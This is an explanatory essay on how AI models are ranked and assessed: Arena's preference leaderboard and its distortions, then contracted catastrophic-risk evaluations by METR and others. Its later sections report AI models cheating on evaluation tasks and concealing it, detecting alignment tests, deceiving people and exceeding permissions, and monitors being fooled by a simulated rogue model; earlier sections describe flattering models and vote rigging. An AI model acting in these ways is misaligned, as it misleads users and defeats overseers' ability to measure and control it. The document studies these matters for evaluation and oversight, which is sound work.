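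This is good evidence that presentation affected the original ranking, but it doesn't show exactly how much it contributed to each model's score. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and makes fewer mistakes, so adjusting for length may remove some credit the model deserved. The adjustment also leaves in the effects of any aspect of style that nobody measured.

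Arena now uses the same technique for other biases. In the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias.

### What the score measures

An Arena score estimates how often people who choose to visit the site prefer a model's answers to those of other models, on prompts they write themselves. Chiang and colleagues expected the visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In the early data, 77 per cent of conversations were in English. About a third of the votes in the November 2026 text ranking concern software and IT, according to Arena (2026). When LMArena introduced an "expert" category in 2025, only 5.5 per cent of prompts qualified, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

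The prompts matter because models differ much more on some tasks than on others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python and 53 per cent on film recommendations. If users submitted more prompts about films and fewer about code, the gap between the two models' scores would shrink even though neither model had changed.

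Rankings also depend on who votes. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers, runs a rival leaderboard whose users vote during ordinary chats. Its method, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also uses the Bradley–Terry model, and it adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. In September 2025 its voters put GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, Opus 4.1 was 92nd and GPT-5 Chat was 126th. The dates and adjustments differ, so the difference in voters may not explain the whole reversal, but anyone claiming that "users prefer" one of these models should specify which users.

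Preference overlaps with correctness. To measure the overlap, Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students at Berkeley 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced a weaker model. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with these experts 73 to 83 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent. The paper attributes most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81 per cent of the crowd's votes but 87 and 89 per cent of the two experts'. On the rating scale, that is a lead of about 250 points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts. The crowd picked the right winner but understated its lead, and an error of that size could easily put two models closer in quality in the wrong order.

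The votes measure usefulness at work less well. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 exchanges, while a model that fixes a company's software may work for hours, and its mistakes may not show until the following week. In June 2026, Arena started a separate ranking for AI agents, which uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes and how often they have to correct it.

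The text votes measure very little about safety, as the founding paper acknowledges, and they may even reward unsafe answers. A novice who asked for help making a pathogen would probably vote for a model that gave it over one that refused, and the over-compliant model would gain points. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work in real agent sessions. These failures are important, but they are different from the ability to help someone make a weapon.

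### When the flattering answer wins

The visitor with the bakery plan may well vote for Model A, because its answer is longer, warmer and better formatted. Having missed the error in their own sums, the visitor may not notice that the model missed it too. The vote would accurately record what the visitor liked, even though the plan would lose them £100 a day.

How often this happens is harder to establish. Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. After an adjustment for tone and emojis, the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But the 64 per cent figure overstates the effect of tone alone. When the regression also includes length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone is only about an eighth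 of the one for length. Cheerfulness is also different from flattery, since a cheerful answer can still state that £800 is less than £900.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators and the automatic judges used in training both favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can exploit this to climb leaderboards. This is worse than a few bad votes, because a developer that trains on the same preferences will build models that give more answers like Model A's.

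In April 2025, OpenAI came close to a natural experiment in relying on user approval. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had followed the users in its own trial, who had seemed to like the new version.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o still ranked 101st on Arena in November 2026, ahead of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which ranked 113th. Twelve places in that part of the table amount to about five points, so voters liked the two models about equally. GPT-5 is much stronger on difficult mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong.

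Voters are probably least swayed by flattery when they can check the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. Flattery is most likely to sway them when they ask because they don't know the answer, which is also when they most need a correct one. Arena has tested more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises. The share of questions on which a model clearly objected ranged from 2 to 91 per cent, and a preference score gives little indication of where a model falls in that range.

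If most voters share a taste for praise, adding more voters would not remove that bias from the ranking. Their votes resemble results from the five evaluators with the same test suite, and another million votes would only measure that taste more precisely.

### Rankings built on fixed tests

Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether responses are judged against known answers or by people's preferences. Arena uses fresh questions and people's preferences, while most independent test-based rankings use fixed questions with known answers.

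Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, runs difficult tests itself and gathers results from others. Its Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, using a curve much like the Bradley–Terry one, with tests in place of opponents. This can place models from different years on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, runs a common set of tests on each new model, combines the results into an index, and publishes it alongside the model's price and speed.

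A test-based version of the bakery question would give each model several hundred business plans with known errors and count the errors it found. Praise and bold headings would not raise the score. Another group could repeat the test next year and get nearly the same result, which is impossible with votes because the visitors and their prompts will have changed. Test-based rankings are the better source for someone who wants to know whether models are getting better at mathematics, or how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

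Fixed tests have their own weaknesses. Their questions leak into training data, and a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right. An index also depends on which tests its makers include and how they weight them, much as Arena's score depends on what its visitors ask. And many things people want from a model have no answer key. A fixed test can't easily establish whether Model B's two blunt sentences would persuade the baker, or whether a longer, kinder answer with the same arithmetic would do better. The votes provide some evidence about that, particularly after the adjustment for length.

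## How leaderboard rankings can be distorted

Voters who prefer the warmer of two answers can unintentionally skew a ranking. Developers can also skew it by choosing what to submit. The company that runs the site and people who vote dishonestly can distort it too.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on the leaderboard, but the version that ranked second was not the one people could download. LMArena, now called Arena, said Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

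The votes behind second place were genuine, but they were for a different model.

### An audit of two million comparisons

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most thorough outside audit of the site so far. Eight of the thirteen worked for Cohere, a developer whose models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had begun the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to be appearing too rarely. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but it also had data that most outsiders lacked.

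The team combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had released most of these records. The team also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, and analysed about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models.

**Private variants.** Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. To identify their developers, the team asked each model who had made it and accepted the answer if it was consistent. They attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Another 16 on the image understanding leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not contest them. LMArena replied that any developer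 could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that the site had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January. The team could not find out how the 27 variants had scored because LMArena gives those results only to the developer.

The two sides also disagreed about whether this was an "unstated policy". LMArena pointed to a March 2024 post in which LMSYS (2024) described preview testing with developers. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear.

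The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 per cent. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in as much as 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for any model from Reka, a start-up, was 3.3 per cent.

LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9 per cent and that the paper had left out models such as Llama. The paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's count. The main disagreement is over whether the split is fair. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Arena's scoring corrects for uneven sampling, so the shares don't necessarily bias the scores, but they do affect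 which developers get the most prompts to learn from.

**Silent removals.** The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models had only 47 names. This affected 88 to 89 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

Removing models can distort scores because the prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 per cent. A model's skill in Russian adds little to its score if the site removes the model before many Russian speakers arrive. The team simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks was shifting, the final order changed. Because the researchers chose the models' strengths themselves, the simulation can't show how far removals have affected Arena's real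 ranking.

**Training on Arena data.** The team trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, drawing 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena conversations. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
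|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted "112 per cent" gain refers to the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 on Arena-Hard, a fixed test with an AI judge. LMArena objected that such a test is not the leaderboard, which is a good reason not to expect the same gain there. However, LMArena's own researchers built Arena-Hard to predict leaderboard results, and the two correlate closely.

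The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena conversations helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show that any developer used them this way. The gain may reflect a real improvement, since a model that has seen more real questions may answer such questions better. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the improvement was narrow. Repeated prompts may also help a developer that has the previous month's data, as 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

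### Picking the best of many scores

Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the data. Suppose a developer tests 10 equally good variants whose true score is 1,400. Their measured scores will vary around 1,400 with a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The scores are right on average, but the developer releases the variant with the highest score, which will average about 1,415.

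The bias equals the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.00 for 27.

| Equal variants tested | Bias with a standard error of 10 | Bias with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The "±10" beside a score in Arena's table is about two standard errors, so the right-hand column applies to it.

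Most of the bias comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, but going from 27 to 50 adds only about 2. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three variants at a time, which would reduce the bias from 20 points to 8 but not remove it. In Arena's text ranking of November 2026, 29 points separated first place from tenth, so an extra 20 points could lift a model past several better ones.

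The team also tried this on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. That was correct, but a developer can still benefit from noise by picking the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, so voters may really have preferred one version.

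### Do fresh votes fix it?

LMArena's main defence is that voting continues after release. The new votes played no part in the developer's choice, so they should be right on average. If the first 1,200 votes gave a score 20 points too high, adding another 1,200 would reduce the error to about 10 points, and adding 10,000 would reduce it to about 2.

LMArena also thinks the original bias was small. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the paper's simulation, describes a test with many identical submissions, in which LMArena put the bias at around 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The method behind the table above gives about 14 for the same case, so the estimate is plausible.

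*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but conflicting figures. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 from testing 20. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which their simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise would produce after 3,000 votes. The paper's figures therefore make sense only if the variants differ in quality, whereas LMArena's estimate assumes they are identical.

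In practice a developer's variants probably do differ, so part of the winner's lead is luck and part is real. Suppose that the true appeal of 27 variants to voters has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the standard error of each score is also 10 points. The winner will score about 28 points above the average variant, but in a fresh set of votes its lead will fall to about 14.

Whether the remaining 14 points are a problem depends on what the developer changed. If the winning variant makes fewer mistakes, testing on the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model, which LMArena regards as part of a benchmark's purpose. If the variant only has a warmer tone, fresh votes won't correct the score, because the new voters like warmth too. LMArena has defended this kind of tuning as well, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps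 models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That defense is reasonable for a ranking of what people like, but not when the public reads the ranking as a measure of ability.

Fresh votes also take time to arrive. Companies announce their rank on launch day, when the score still depends mostly on the votes that led them to choose the model. A developer that replaces its model every few weeks could launch each one with a score inflated by luck. Fresh votes can't help if the released model isn't the one visitors tested, as with Llama 4.

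Arena could remove the lucky part of a model's score at once by discarding votes cast before the model's release. It has done something similar at least once. According to its changelog, in July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. It gave no reason for the change.

### What Arena changed

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as the paper had recommended. It also has a rule that would have caught the Llama 4 switch. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it.

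Arena chose to label the scores of privately tested models rather than limit private testing. It first promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has instead applied a "preliminary" tag to every model it first tested anonymously. This tag covers more models, but it stays only until there are "enough" fresh votes, and the policy doesn't specify how many.

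Arena has not adopted the paper's most important recommendation, which was to publish the score of every variant tested. Developers can still test as many variants as the site can handle, see the results privately and withdraw those that score poorly.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison asked for a footnote on each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores. Readers could then estimate how much of a model's lead was luck.

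In one respect, a lucky score is now easier to get. In 2025 LMArena generally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval around its score was already narrow enough. Arena now requires at least 1,000, though it says it typically collects more. The standard error is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, compared with about 6 at 3,000. The policy has also become vaguer about sampling. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentioned extra sampling for new and leading models, but the October version leaves that example out.

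Nobody outside Arena appears to have repeated the audit with data from 2026, so the current size of these distortions is unknown. The company leaves private comparisons out of the data it releases, so an outsider repeating the audit would have to collect them from the live site again.

### Planted votes

Two studies from 2025 examined how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank. Both used simulations based on past votes and did not alter the live leaderboard.

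Arena's own developers worked on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The study assumed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model 95 per cent of the time despite the hidden names. It then took about 700 votes to move the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 to move the fifth-placed model there. Because any one model appears in only a small share of comparisons, the attacker would need about 45,000 visits to cast the 700 votes and about 206,000 to cast the 3,100. Limits on each visitor, bot detection and logins therefore make an attack considerably more expensive, and the site added or strengthened such defences during the work. Its operators knew of no real attempt at manipulation, although a careful one would be hard to spot.

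In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a more efficient rigging strategy could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. In one example, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a small Microsoft model by one place, while rigged votes raised it by 15.

New models are the most exposed to false votes because they have the fewest genuine ones. If a model has won half of 4,000 genuine votes, 200 false wins would raise its win rate to 52.4 per cent and its rating by about 17 points. The same 200 would add less than 4 points to the rating of a model with 20,000 votes.

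Careless voting can also distort rankings somewhat. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which replacing 10 per cent of votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few honest votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

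In both votes, the model that had been second lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns votes into scores. If the formula gives a model a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
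|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The researchers searched for the two most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The top two models were almost tied, so removing a few carefully chosen votes could reverse their order. The basketball figure shows that first place can be fragile outside AI too. Confidence intervals are meant to reveal near-ties, but in some of the leaderboards that Huang and colleagues checked, the intervals put one model alone in first place even though removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead.

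MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it had expert voters and better prompts. It also compared only six models, and top models are harder to displace when the gaps between models are wide.

### Who pays Arena

Arena's rankings are free, but since September 2025 it has sold detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. It sells them to AI developers and other businesses, according to the Chinese news report *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). Some of the companies whose models Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, or potential ones. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose debt they rate pay for the ratings.

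Arena's annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026, when investors valued the company at $1.7 billion, and had more than tripled by June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* reported that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, with Salesforce Ventures and a16z among the other investors. Several of these firms have also invested in the companies that Arena ranks. For example, Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

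None of this is evidence that Arena has sold a rank, which it has a strong reason not to do. Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs, and developers pay for its data partly because the public trusts the leaderboard. A proven case of favouritism could destroy that trust.

Subtler favours would be harder to detect. Arena decides how often each model appears, which categories get their own ranking, and how to calculate the scores. In September and October 2026 it changed two of the measures in its ranking of AI agents, and many models moved up or down after the second change. Arena publicly gave sensible reasons for both changes, but a company in its position will often have to choose between sensible methods that favour different customers.

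The commercial conflict matters most in private testing. Arena gives developers conversation data from their unreleased models to help improve them, so a developer that tests more variants receives more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Arena's policy allows every developer to test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", so Arena decides who gets testing capacity when it is short. Without published counts of the variants each developer has tested, outsiders can't check whether paying customers get more capacity.

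## Contracted assessments of catastrophic risk

Developers contract outside assessors to test for dangers that Arena's voters can't judge, such as a model helping a novice make a pathogen or continuing to run undetected inside its developer's network. Assessors get access that the public lacks, and in return they accept confidentiality terms, a tight schedule and usually some kind of review before they publish.

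Contracted assessors may test a single model, review a developer's argument that its models are safe enough, or study several developers at once. METR has published work of all three kinds since May 2026.

### Who tests for what

No assessor covers every catastrophic risk. Before launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI arranged separate outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed against its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI names several of the specialists it uses. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its report *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

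| Organisation | Main risks it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control over AI agents, and AI that speeds up AI research | Time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete |
| Apollo Research | Models that covertly work against their developers | A test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose |
| SecureBio | Help with biological weapons | The Virology Capabilities Test |
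| Irregular | Cyberattacks | An assessment of GPT-5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several, including cyberattacks and weak safeguards | An attack that got GPT-5.5 past its cyber safeguards |
| CAISI (US), since renamed CAISSI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Joint work with OpenAI |

The assessors have some ties to the government testers. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so their methods may overlap.

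OpenAI also recruits individual experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version of the model. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This is cheaper than a trial with real novices, but it relies on experts' judgments of what novices could do, which may be wrong.

### From scope to report

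The assessor and the developer first agree on the question the assessment should answer. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the summary of the *System Card* (2026) published with the model, Anthropic gave its own verdict on the model's research abilities and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Someone who read only that summary might conclude that outsiders had confirmed the verdict.

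Under OpenAI's sample contract, unreleased models and all their outputs are confidential, and assessors need written approval before they publish. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. One drawback of these precautions is that few colleagues can check the work while it is under way.

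The developer then supplies the model, sometimes in several versions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a setup guide for its Codex coding tool and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. Testing time is usually short. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and, a few weeks later, ten with Opus 5.5.

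During those days the assessor has to get the model to perform as well as it can. Performance depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and retry after a mistake. It also depends on how many tokens the model may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the British institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the limit. A score from a test like this is a lower bound on what the model can do.

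Evaluators read transcripts as well as adding up scores. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not holding back. But in 52 per cent of the reasoning samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the scores alone would suggest.

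Finally, the developer reviews the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The result often appears as a few pages in the system card. Publication can come weeks after the testing. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them on 9 November.

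### One model, three answers

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If *h* is a model's time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *k* = 1 and a horizon of 8 hours, the model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour ones. The curve has the same shape as the one that Arena uses.

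METR fits the curve to the model's successes and failures on a suite of software tasks. In January, it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A strong model completes nearly all of the short tasks, so its estimate depends largely on the few long ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the long tasks. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests, and in another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model tested with the same harness. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

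| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

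It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

METR also thought that OpenAI would probably notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly and OpenAI detected and reported incidents of this kind. This inference is shaky, because OpenAI can report only the incidents it caught. METR acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model might have learnt to avoid detection, and that no traditional test before release could settle the matter.

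METR relied less on its own tests in its later evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but could not find one. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, supplemented by a few of its own tests. For Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on Anthropic's information and a single research task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

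As models become too capable for the tests to measure, an outside evaluation becomes more like a review of the developer's evidence. An assessor can still notice weak reasoning or inconsistent numbers, but is much less likely to notice an honest mistake in the developer's measurements.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR reviews some of them. In a 2025 pilot, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the corresponding risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". But it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests missed.

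METR published a more critical review in May of the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research. Such AI could speed up the development of weapons or of more dangerous AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, treated this as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the tests that Anthropic used for this purpose, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

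If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported, accurately, that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is far from a very low risk.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, any bias would tend to make the results more reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a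 no.

METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, a problem that better survey questions would not fix. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. Anthropic could not have cited those months of use when it released the model.

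The review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic two versions on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Correcting the miscounted answer removed one significant issue, but METR still found the evidence inadequate. By then the more capable Claude Mythos Preview existed, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR also left largely unexamined the argument's claim that AI research would be the first dangerous field AI automated, because it lacked the necessary expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity. METR was the only assessor reviewing this claim, which may need several because it spans several specialities.

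### The August report

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), splits its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. This makes reviewing easier because reviewers can specify which claim an objection affects. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in the report.

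METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different amounts of information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data, because that review was part of a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research.

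In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful because models can cross it while the risk is still low and there is time to prepare, so Anthropic could be right about the risk and still have missed that its models had crossed the threshold.

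The better-informed review reached the more awkward finding, though the two covered different subjects, so the extra access may not be the reason.

### Four companies at once

In November 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of assessing loss-of-control risk across the whole industry. METR did the assessment in February and March 2026 and published it in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

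The report examines whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

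The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a rogue model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. A monitor can read the equivalent from a real model, because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

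METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on the company looking for a rogue deployment, or at least noticing enough to start looking.

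METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassurance applied only for a short time. The assessment also covered only four developers, and METR relied on them for some facts it could not easily check, such as whether they had deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to the METR posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

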